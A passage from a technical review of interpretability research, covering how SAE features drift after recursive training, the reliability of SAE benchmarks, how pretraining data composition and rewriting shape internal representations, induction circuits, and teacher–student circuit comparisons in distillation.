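where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the misled probe's accuracies before and after, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. If these are 70%, 80% and 90%, the score is 0.5, because switching off the gender latents recovered half of the lost accuracy.

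Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, uses one probe per class. The researchers switch off the latents most closely tied to class $i$ and record the new accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of the probe for each class $j$, which was $A_j$ before:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If switching off a class's own latents lowers its probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average and the other probes' accuracy by 3, the score is 0.17. A high score means the latents for one class can be removed without much harm to the others. Both tests are causal only in a limited sense, since they measure the effect on a probe and not on what the model writes.

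At generation 5, Pythia showed SCR damage for most numbers of switched-off latents between 2 and 100, and finetuning did not consistently remove it. Gemma showed SCR damage in later generations, usually more at deeper layers, and finetuning reduced the damage but did not always eliminate it. TPP damage stayed near zero or changed sign in Pythia and had no clear pattern in Gemma.

Little can be concluded from the disagreement, because the tests themselves are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the benchmark suite that Gupte and colleagues used, and recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The audit included artificial activations built from known features, so Chanin could construct a perfect SAE for comparison. With ten latents switched off, this perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 50 or more, better SAEs tended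 to get lower SCR scores. TPP scores with ten latents had no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features, and on a real model, TPP scores at 50 or more latents fell as the SAE trained for longer. Positive SCR damage at the larger settings could therefore mean that the SAE had improved. SCR with ten latents did broadly track quality among the trained SAEs, so damage at small settings is weak evidence that the SAE got worse.

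Sparse probing did better in the audit, although it is noisy. Chanin tested one unchanged SAE five times at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one of the layers Gupte and colleagues studied. From the spread of the scores, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable with a one-latent probe, or by 1.2 points with five latents. An isolated small gap at that layer could easily be noise. Pythia's loss is more convincing because it grew over successive generations.

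### Two SAEs on the same model

Some of the variation between SAEs comes from their random starting weights rather than from the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents per token, depended more on the starting weights than the classic design with a sparsity penalty.

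This is a good reason to finetune an old SAE when the model changes, as Gupte and colleagues did, instead of training a new one. A new SAE could differ from the old one in more than half of its latents even if the model had not changed. But finetuning the SAE leaves the cause of Pythia's loss of localization unclear. The model may have entangled its concepts, or finetuning the SAE may have left it with a poor arrangement of latents that a new SAE on the same model would avoid.

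The second possibility is serious because reconstruction can recover long before the latents settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained from different starting weights on a small arithmetic transformer stopped improving in reconstruction by epoch 20 but kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. The paper reports the same separation in three Pythia models, including Pythia-160M. A short refit could therefore restore Pythia's reconstruction while leaving the latents unsettled. If so, longer training might restore localization.

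Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that fail to reappear from one SAE to another. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the latents appeared in nearly all the other SAEs, and about a tenth appeared in almost none. Further training reduced that tenth to about 8%, where it levelled off. But the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied roughly the same subspace, which had fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable latents. The SAEs seem to have learned different axes within the same subspace, much like the rotation in the linear model, though without any training on synthetic data.

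Most of these unstable latents seem to matter little. They tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words, and switching off many of them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions. An auditor would lose very little if recursive training had scrambled only latents like these. The losses in Pythia are harder to dismiss because they were on tasks about the meaning and type of a passage.

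### Good scores on random models

SAEs can also score well when the model they are trained on has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. They used a standard automated test in which a language model reads passages where a latent is active, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to judge where the latent is active in other passages. In many settings, both the test scores and the reconstruction scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones.

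This seems to happen because text itself has a structure that random weights preserve. A latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe, and it can exist without the model having learned anything. When Heap and colleagues counted how many distinct tokens each latent responded to, they did find that latents in later layers became less tied to single tokens in trained models but not in random ones. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs on trained models find something real, but not that these SAEs find nothing real. Repeatability is a better check here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared across SAEs collapsed, although many of the latents still had plausible descriptions.

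In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 225 latents active per token, a single latent from this SAE classified passages with 70% accuracy, the same as one from a fully trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any common concept by chance.

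That weakens the reassuring result for Gemma. If an SAE with random directions can do as well on this test as a trained one, a small probing gap after finetuning does not show that the latents are as good as they were. A recovery in reconstruction quality does not show it either. Korznikov and colleagues also fitted four SAE designs to artificial activations in which some features were much rarer than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all of those features were among the most frequent. Like the linear autoencoder, real SAE designs can therefore miss rare concepts and still score respectably.

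### Drift or general damage

The control shows that generated text caused the extra misfit in the frozen SAEs, but not which property of that text was responsible. By generation 5, Pythia had become much worse at predicting human text, and that deterioration alone may have changed its activations. Training on human text with some of the words scrambled might make an SAE fit just as poorly. To separate the effect of deterioration from any effect specific to self-generated text, a researcher would need another control that had become equally bad at prediction without training on its own output. Results from the full-SAE probes stayed close to the control's, which is evidence against a wholesale loss of information but does not rule out milder damage.

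Of the two main findings, the staleness of frozen SAEs is also the better supported. It appeared in both models and, in Pythia, with every SAE design. The lasting loss of localization appeared only in Pythia, at the one layer that Gupte and colleagues examined. They trained each lineage once, because training five generations takes a lot of compute. Their error bars show only the variation across repeated finetuning of the SAEs, so a second Pythia lineage with a different random seed might lose more localization or none.

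None of the 35 tasks involves deception, refusal or harmful intent, and both models are base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants or refuse requests. A safety monitor would often have to detect things that are rarer in text than French or sports news, and the experiment gives no direct evidence about how well the latents for those things would keep working.

Gupte and colleagues left out human text to isolate the effect of training on a model's own output. Drift should be milder with the mixed and rephrased data that developers normally use. But these models were trained on only about 26 million generated tokens over all five generations, while some developers use trillions. The drift in Pythia and Gemma is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an SAE would become outdated on a commercial model.

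## Pretraining experiments: how the mix of text affects the way concepts are stored

Gupte and colleagues trained existing models further, while other researchers have pretrained small models from scratch. Pretraining lets them choose every document, change one property of the text and compare how the resulting models store the same concept. These experiments can show whether the change makes the concept easier or harder to read, and where in the model the concept ends up. They don't test whether a tool fitted to one model would work on another, because two models trained separately usually arrange their activations differently.

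### Leaving out text about a concept

Developers usually filter hateful text out of web corpora. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model that rarely sees such text also forms a poorer internal concept of toxicity. They define the entanglement of a feature as the largest overlap between its direction and the direction of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

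where each $v$ has length 1. In the earlier toy model, with three features 120 degrees apart, every feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If training instead pushed legal text and fiction nearly onto one line, at right angles to deception, the entanglement of deception would fall to almost 0 and that of the other two would rise to almost 1. A probe could then read deception with little interference, and a steering vector could change it without disturbing the rest.

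Li and colleagues began with a toy transformer whose residual stream has only four numbers. They trained it on sequences of four symbols from three simple random processes. Each process has four characteristic sequences, so the model needs 12 feature directions, and these cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions. For $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, the most entangled feature must reach at least

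$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11\times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

The researchers varied how much data one process contributed and trained ten models at each setting. Features of the other processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above this floor. Features of the scarce process were even more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the others as the process contributed more data.

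The larger experiment used OLMo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained every copy on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus, and varied the share of added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. They fitted a linear probe for toxicity to each attention head, a unit within an attention layer that gathers its own information from other tokens. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none (p = 0.0002). The gain was only about one percentage point, but more heads had unusually high accuracy, which matters for steering because Li and colleagues steer only the 30 most accurate heads.

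The effect on steering was much larger. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one also trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is an automated score from 0 to 100 for the model's output, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
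| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering, and its loss barely rose. When the share of 4chan text exceeded 10%, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model. For two common finetuning methods, the best share of 4chan text was 10–15%.

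The losses fit the entanglement explanation less well. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model that had seen 4chan and by 0.28 in the other. If the toxicity direction had simply become better separated from everything else, steering along it should have raised the loss less in the model that had seen 4chan, at every strength. The experiment shows that the direction became more effective for reducing toxicity, but the evidence that it became less entangled comes mainly from the toy model.

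These models were trained only on human writing, from C4 and 4chan, so any lesson for synthetic corpora is an inference. Safety-trained generators seldom write hateful or violent text, so a corpus of their output is in effect filtered even if nobody filters it. A model trained mostly on such a corpus might represent toxicity poorly, and toxicity probes and steering vectors might work less well on it. Adding ordinary web pages would supply some of the missing examples, and the experiment suggests that a moderate share could be enough.

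### How often a fact must appear

It is hard to count how often a concept like toxicity occurs in a corpus, but facts are easier to count because a researcher can search for the names involved. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses such counts to study when a model starts to store a type of fact in a simple linear form.

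Take the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ the final activation that produces "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps separate the two, but for some relations a single linear map approximates them well for nearly every musician:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ for each relation from eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit the activation for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits succeeded.

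In the OLMo models, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object had appeared together in the same training sequence, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Relations consistently passed a 90% success rate once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training they reached these counts. The most frequent relations already had a good linear map after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

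A model can know a rare fact without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits made with the linear map worked. A team that relied on the map would underestimate what the model knew.

Adding rewritten pages to a corpus might push some relations past these thresholds and leave others below them. Suppose a team keeps its original pages and adds five rewrites of each. A relation whose pairs appeared together 200 times on average would then have about 1,200 co-occurrences, enough to pass the OLMo-7B threshold. A relation that started at 20 would reach 120 and stay well below it. If the generator leaves a rare detail out of its rewrites, the detail gains no mentions, and under a fixed token budget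 it may lose some as rewrites displace other pages. Common facts would then become easier to read and edit, while rare ones would stay as hard as before or get harder.

This prediction depends on rewrites having the same effect as independent mentions, which Merullo and colleagues did not test. Their result is also a correlation across 24 relations, so common relations may be linear partly for reasons other than their frequency. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same facts and vary only the number of rewrites.

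The correlation can also be used in reverse, to estimate how often a name appeared in training from the quality of a model's linear maps. When Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression for this on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, against 42% for a regression that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. This might help outsiders find out which subjects appear often in a closed model's training data, though individual estimates can be far off. For the constellation Boötes, the regression estimated nearly a million occurrences, but the true count was 2,817.

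### Models trained on formulaic stories

Generated corpora repeat phrases as well as facts. TinyStories is an extreme case: 59% of its children's stories contain the words "once upon a time". *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more varied alternative, with 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. Each prompt specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, as well as the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in these stories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of them.

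To see whether this repetition affects a model's weights, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each corpus, using a simplified design whose weights show directly how strongly each token promotes every possible next token. They then looked at the unusually large entries in these weights. In both models, many of these entries joined two pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model had more entries that joined two whole words. Its strongest entry linked the start of a document to "once", and the entry from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. About 6–10% of its large entries involved stray characters from encoding errors in the corpus. In the SimpleStories model, whole-word pairs were spread more evenly among the large entries.

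Models wrote both corpora, so the comparison tests the effect of repetition rather than the difference between synthetic and natural text. It also covers only what a single layer does with the current token. Still, it shows that a generator's stock phrases can become more prominent in the weights than patterns that are more informative about English.

SimpleStories is also useful for interpretability because the prompt behind each story supplies labels. Finke and colleagues fitted probes for topic, theme, style and narrative feature to models of several sizes. In the two larger models they probed, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers, which suggests that these models compute the labels internally instead of taking them directly from single words. The labels are imperfect because the generator doesn't always follow its prompt closely. Another model that read the finished stories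 recovered the topic in 49% of cases but the theme in only 23%. Finke and colleagues also included themes such as betrayal and cooperation because they expected researchers to use the models to study alignment. Researchers can add a concept to a synthetic corpus by including it in the prompts, whereas the violent stories found in TinyStories were absent from SimpleStories even though nobody removed them.

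Researchers have developed some interpretability methods on small models trained on TinyStories, because these models write coherent English and are easy to analyze. A method that works well on them may depend on their formulaic training text and do worse on a model trained on web text.

### Text that a program generates

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on program-generated strings of matched brackets and then on ordinary text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the same loss with a third fewer tokens than one trained only on ordinary text. Attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained important for performance on grammar tests, so some of the structure survived the later training.

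Useful structure forms in different parts of the model depending on the rule used to generate the training data. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on one rule at a time, such as repeating a sequence or deleting its duplicates. They then copied only the attention layers or only the MLP layers into an otherwise random model and trained it on a new task. A model that had learned to repeat sequences reached only 19% accuracy at looking up an item in a list, but keeping only its attention layers raised accuracy to 99%. The attention layers held a reusable way of finding earlier tokens, while the MLP layers held something specific to the old task that interfered with the new one.

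For reversed addition, by contrast, the MLP layers gave better results than the attention layers. Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention layers from one model with MLP layers from another, and the combined model did well on all four of their test tasks.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a longer study with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, found that attention layers carried most of the benefit of pretraining on program-made text for computer code, while MLP layers carried more of it for natural language. The MLP result is surprising because researchers often think of these layers as storing facts, and the program-made text contains none. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for web text. Its models first learned to predict grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Resetting the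 attention layers afterwards did the most damage, and keeping the MLP layers made later language learning worse. We therefore can't expect any single component to carry over from every kind of program-made text.

Some of the benefit might come from better-scaled weights rather than from anything the model has learned. To check this, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Performance on algorithmic tasks fell sharply. But in earlier experiments by Shinnick and colleagues, language modelling kept part of its gain after shuffling, so better-scaled weights may explain some of that gain.

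### Which structures survive

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) precisely identified one structure that survives when a model's vocabulary is replaced. They first trained a "donor" model with 127 million parameters on English, German, Turkish, sequences of part-of-speech tags, or a bracket language in which pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". They then replaced the vocabulary and all the weights tied to it, and trained the rest of the model on new English text, so anything that carried over had to be in the attention and MLP layers.

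After 10 million words of the new text, the best English, German and Turkish donors had lowered perplexity by 45%, 35% and 37% respectively, compared with a model that started from random weights. The best donors trained on part-of-speech tags and brackets had lowered it by 20% and 11%. Because German and Turkish helped so much, most of the advantage could not have come from knowledge of English.

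Fittschen and colleagues traced it to an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns regardless of what the tokens mean. If the text contains "a b c" and later "b", the circuit predicts "c". It needs two kinds of attention head. At each position, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to the residual stream, so the position of "c" records that "b" came before it. When "b" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds that record and copies "c" to the output.

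To test the explanation, the researchers copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from the English donor into an otherwise randomly initialized model. After training on 30 million words, this model had 79% of the donor's advantage, compared with 37% when six random heads from the same layers replaced the circuit's heads. The researchers also built the circuit by hand, setting its weights from a few measurements of how the donor's heads behaved. This gave the full advantage without any earlier training.

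When Fittschen and colleagues trained the English donor three times with different random seeds, its induction heads remained in nearly the same places, and the scores of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.97 between runs. But three runs that started from one set of random weights had no induction head in common. A tool that monitors a particular head could therefore keep working across models that inherit it from the same donor, but it would monitor the wrong head in a model that formed its induction heads on its own.

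The donor model trained on brackets had no induction heads to pass on. The models trained from it formed them while training on ordinary English, at 19 different places across the three runs. But program-generated text can teach a similar mechanism if its rules require it. The models trained on cellular automata had 22 times as many heads that match earlier patterns as random models did.

The advantage of natural-language donors faded once the randomly initialized models had formed their own induction circuits, after about 15 to 30 million words. At 300 million words, the English donor was no longer clearly better than a random start, while the best bracket donor still gave a 3% lower perplexity, for unknown reasons. Fittschen and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which the gains from such early training varied with model size, tokenizer and language, or disappeared when the comparison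 model started from better random weights. An internal structure can thus remain after its effect on performance has disappeared, so two models with the same perplexity may still have heads in different positions because they were trained differently.

A model can reuse computations it learned from synthetic text without interpreting new text in the old terms. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (Budnikov and Yamshchikov, 2025) trained models on bracket languages, then retrained only the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output, on TinyStories. Before this retraining, the embeddings differed mainly by whether a bracket was opening or closing and by its type. Afterwards, the English words did not split into "opening" and "closing" groups.

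However, probes recovered less information from its vocabulary. For simple properties of a word, such as whether it is a plural noun, they scored 0.68–0.70 on average, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on TinyStories from the start. Chance is 0.5 for most of these properties. Budnikov and Yamshchikov kept the rest of the network frozen for this test, so the gap would probably be smaller after ordinary training.

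### Rewriting the same biographies

The clearest evidence that rewriting changes how a model stores information comes from an early experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on biographies of these people, changing only how the text presented the facts. They then finetuned each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

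In the basic version, every person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order. The model predicted the first token of each fact in this text with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% of the questions correctly. Five wordings in a fixed order gave 41%, and one wording in five different orders gave 70%, so varying the order helped more than varying the words.

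Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason by using probes to predict each fact from each model's activations at different points in the biographies. In the basic version, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model seemed to have learned that someone with a particular birth date, university and subject works at Meta, without linking the employer to the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost perfect before any of the facts had appeared, so the name alone was enough to predict the employer.

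This change in where facts are stored affects whether tools can detect them. A probe trained to read a person's employer at the person's name would work on the model trained on varied text. On the other model it would detect almost nothing, even though that model can recite the whole biography. Here, more rewriting made the internals easier to read, whereas several generations of self-training had made individual latents in Pythia less useful. This may be because Allen-Zhu and Li's rewrites kept every fact fixed and varied the text around it, while a model that samples freely from itself can lose both facts and variety.

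Rewriting some people's biographies also helped the model answer questions about people whose biographies had not changed. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When the language model Llama wrote the biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing showed that the model attached facts about the original people more directly to their names. Adding a general corpus of books and Wikipedia pages did not have this effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies. A team that rewrites part of its corpus may therefore change how the model stores facts from the rest.

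Most of these experiments used templates and models with 124 million parameters. The probes were not quite linear, because Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a small adjustment to the token embeddings. Their later work found similar results with data on 20 million people and models of up to a billion parameters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) generalises the design by letting researchers set exactly which facts appear in which templates, and also finds that low diversity can harm generalisation.

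*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models learned from a similar set of biographies over the course of training. The models first learned general statistics, such as which universities are common. Performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and the models learned facts about individuals only after that. During the plateau, the attention layers were learning to look back at the person's name when predicting a fact. Giving a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one made the plateau disappear.

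Uneven data shortened the standstill because the model could build its mechanism for retrieving facts from a few people who appeared often. It also slowed the learning of facts about rare people. A corpus with many rewrites of popular pages might similarly help the model develop a reliable way to retrieve facts early, but give it fewer chances to learn rare facts.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that finetuning on facts about new people quickly corrupted the facts already stored in the MLP layers. If a probe can no longer find an old fact after further training, the probe may still work but the model may have lost the fact. To check, a team could ask the model for the fact in several ways before refitting the probe.

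### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks at scale

Biographies are a small and artificial test of rewriting. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of synthetic pretraining text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of text from a 7-billion-parameter generator. The first was web pages rephrased either in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and the second was textbook chapters written from keywords.

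Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web pages, but mixing one third rephrased text with two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast with large data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. They saw no sign that rephrased text would degrade performance at foreseeable scales.

Models trained only on textbooks did worse, with notably higher loss on many kinds of human text, especially with small data budgets. A mixture of two thirds textbooks and one third web pages also did worse than web pages alone, but a mixture with one third textbooks overtook web pages after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues describe the textbook results as largely consistent with predictions from the work on model collapse.

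That description needs some care, because there was only one round of training on generated text, so errors could not build up over generations. The researchers also estimated the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. Nearly every mixture with synthetic text, including those with synthetic textbooks, had a lower estimated loss than web pages alone. This conflicts with the prediction that any share of synthetic text must leave a model permanently worse, although the estimates extrapolate far beyond the models they trained.

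The difference between rephrased pages and textbooks fits the idea that text tied to a human source keeps more variety. Counts of single tokens support this only weakly. Synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range of tokens than web pages, but web pages did not give the best results even though they matched the test text most closely. Rephrased pages from a 70-billion-parameter model were no better for training than those from an 8-billion-parameter model, and in the encyclopedic style they were worse.

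Kang and colleagues measured loss, not representations, so their results don't show whether training on rephrased text makes concepts easier to probe or whether training on textbooks makes their representations more scattered.

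## Teacher–student comparisons: what distillation changes inside a model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, so researchers can compare the two models' internals directly. They test whether a student that copies its teacher's output also develops similar internals. Without that similarity, an interpretability tool fitted to the teacher would not work on the student.

### Two practices called distillation

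In one practice, the student reads existing text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If $f_i(x)$ is a model's raw score, or logit, for token $i$ after the context $x$, its probabilities at temperature $T$ are

$$p_i^T(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

Writing $p_t$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_s$ for the student's, training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

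$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i p_{t,i}^T(x)\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}^T(x)}{p_{s,i}^T(x)}\right]$$

This is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. A temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more weight. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 90%, "Sydney" at 9% and "Melbourne" at 1%. At $T=2$ these become 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher gives more probability.

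In the other practice, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it like any other text. Only this practice is synthetic-data training in the strict sense. The preceding text also comes from the teacher, and at each position the student is trained on only one sampled token, usually "Canberra" and occasionally "Sydney". Over many samples, the student learns the same probabilities as it would by matching the teacher at $T=1$, though with sampling noise.

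*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) provides the most detailed comparisons of teachers with their students. All three students learned by matching their teacher's probabilities. DistilGPT2 trained on web pages, DistilBERT on Wikipedia and books, and Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B, on 94 billion tokens from a corpus built to pretrain another model. These comparisons can show how matching a teacher's probabilities changes a model's internals, but not how training on generated text changes them.

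### How a student reorganises a circuit

Haskins and Adams mainly compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. The models had to continue a number sequence scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers scored each model by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. GPT-2 scored 6.1, so it assigned the correct number about 450 times the probability of the last number in the prompt. DistilGPT2 scored 3.75, a ratio of about 43.

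To find the circuit responsible, Haskins and Adams switched off attention heads and MLP layers by replacing their activations with averages from prompts with corrupted number sequences. They kept a component in the circuit if switching it off lowered the score by at least 20%. Both models lost about a fifth of their score when everything outside the circuit was switched off, and fell slightly below zero when only the circuit was switched off.

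The researchers worked out what each head did from its attention pattern, and checked this with probes and by copying activations between prompts. Three important heads had clear counterparts in the student, but the student depended on each of them much more:

| Role | GPT-2 head | DistilGPT2 head | Drop in GPT-2 | Drop in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33.18% | 87.73% |
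| Move them to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 41.64% | 72.83% |
| Find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 34.94% | 77.57% |

Other parts of the circuit merged or disappeared. The student's MLP layer 4 resembled both of the teacher's MLP layers 9 and 10, which compute the next number. The student had no counterpart to a teacher head that mainly recorded the previous number, or to an MLP layer that made the teacher more likely to repeat the last number. Dropping that MLP layer probably helped. The student's head for finding the next number was also more specialised. In the teacher, GPT-2, this head's five strongest output tokens included the correct number in 87% of examples and the last given number in 59%. In the student, DistilGPT2, the figures were 97% and 4%.

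In each row of the table, the teacher's head and the student's head have the same number within their layers, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the student had learned the heads from scratch. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) notes that DistilGPT2 was initialized with weights from every other layer of GPT-2. The student therefore probably inherited these heads and kept them through training. Imitating the teacher's output might not have produced them on its own.

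### What the alignment score adds

Finding circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also developed an automatic score. They match each teacher component to the student component with the most similar activations. The influence of a component is the loss of performance from switching it off, divided by the largest such loss in the same model. Let $s_i$ be the similarity of the $i$-th matched pair, $u_i$ the influence of its teacher component and $w_i$ that of its student component. Over $n$ pairs, the alignment score is

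$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\bigl(1-|u_i-w_i|\bigr)$$

The score comparing teacher and student is high when matched components have similar activations and matter about equally to the task. On the number task, it was 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.89 for BERT and DistilBERT. The BERT models' task scores were closer together than the GPT-2 models', so closer performance did not mean more similar internals.

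The score can also be high when the student lacks one of the teacher's mechanisms. In indirect object identification, a model must complete a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the correct name by 3.26 logits, while DistilGPT2 slightly preferred the wrong one, yet their alignment score was 0.92. One reason may be that most of GPT-2's 156 heads and MLP layers have little influence on any one task, and two components that both have little influence count as similar. Completely losing five crucial components would lower a perfect score by only about 3%.

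### Is it imitation or size?

Haskins and Adams found greater reliance on single components in all three model pairs. The table shows the average drop in performance on the number task, in percentage points, when one component is switched off.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | 3.06 | 12.24 | 4.0 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | 6.26 | 16.89 | 2.7 |
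| Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron 4B | 0.84 | 2.20 | 2.6 |

They attribute this to the students' smaller size, which leaves less room for backup components. Some of the difference may arise because each student has half as many layers as its teacher. If the same total effect were spread over half as many components, the average drop would double, which leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2 to explain. The amount of compression doesn't explain the pattern by itself either, since Minitron lost the largest share of its teacher's parameters but had the smallest gap in percentage points.

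To separate the effects of size from those of imitation, a researcher would need a student-sized model trained on the same text without a teacher. Haskins and Adams did not have one, but other studies have compared models of equal size. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and from a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. On school mathematics problems, the paper reports that the distilled version was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers but remained vulnerable to losing early and middle ones. Training on a teacher's text therefore does not necessarily make a model more fragile.

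Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, compared distilled students with same-sized models that had either no further training or ordinary finetuning. They measured how combinations of input words affect a model's score for the correct output. For the words in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

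$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

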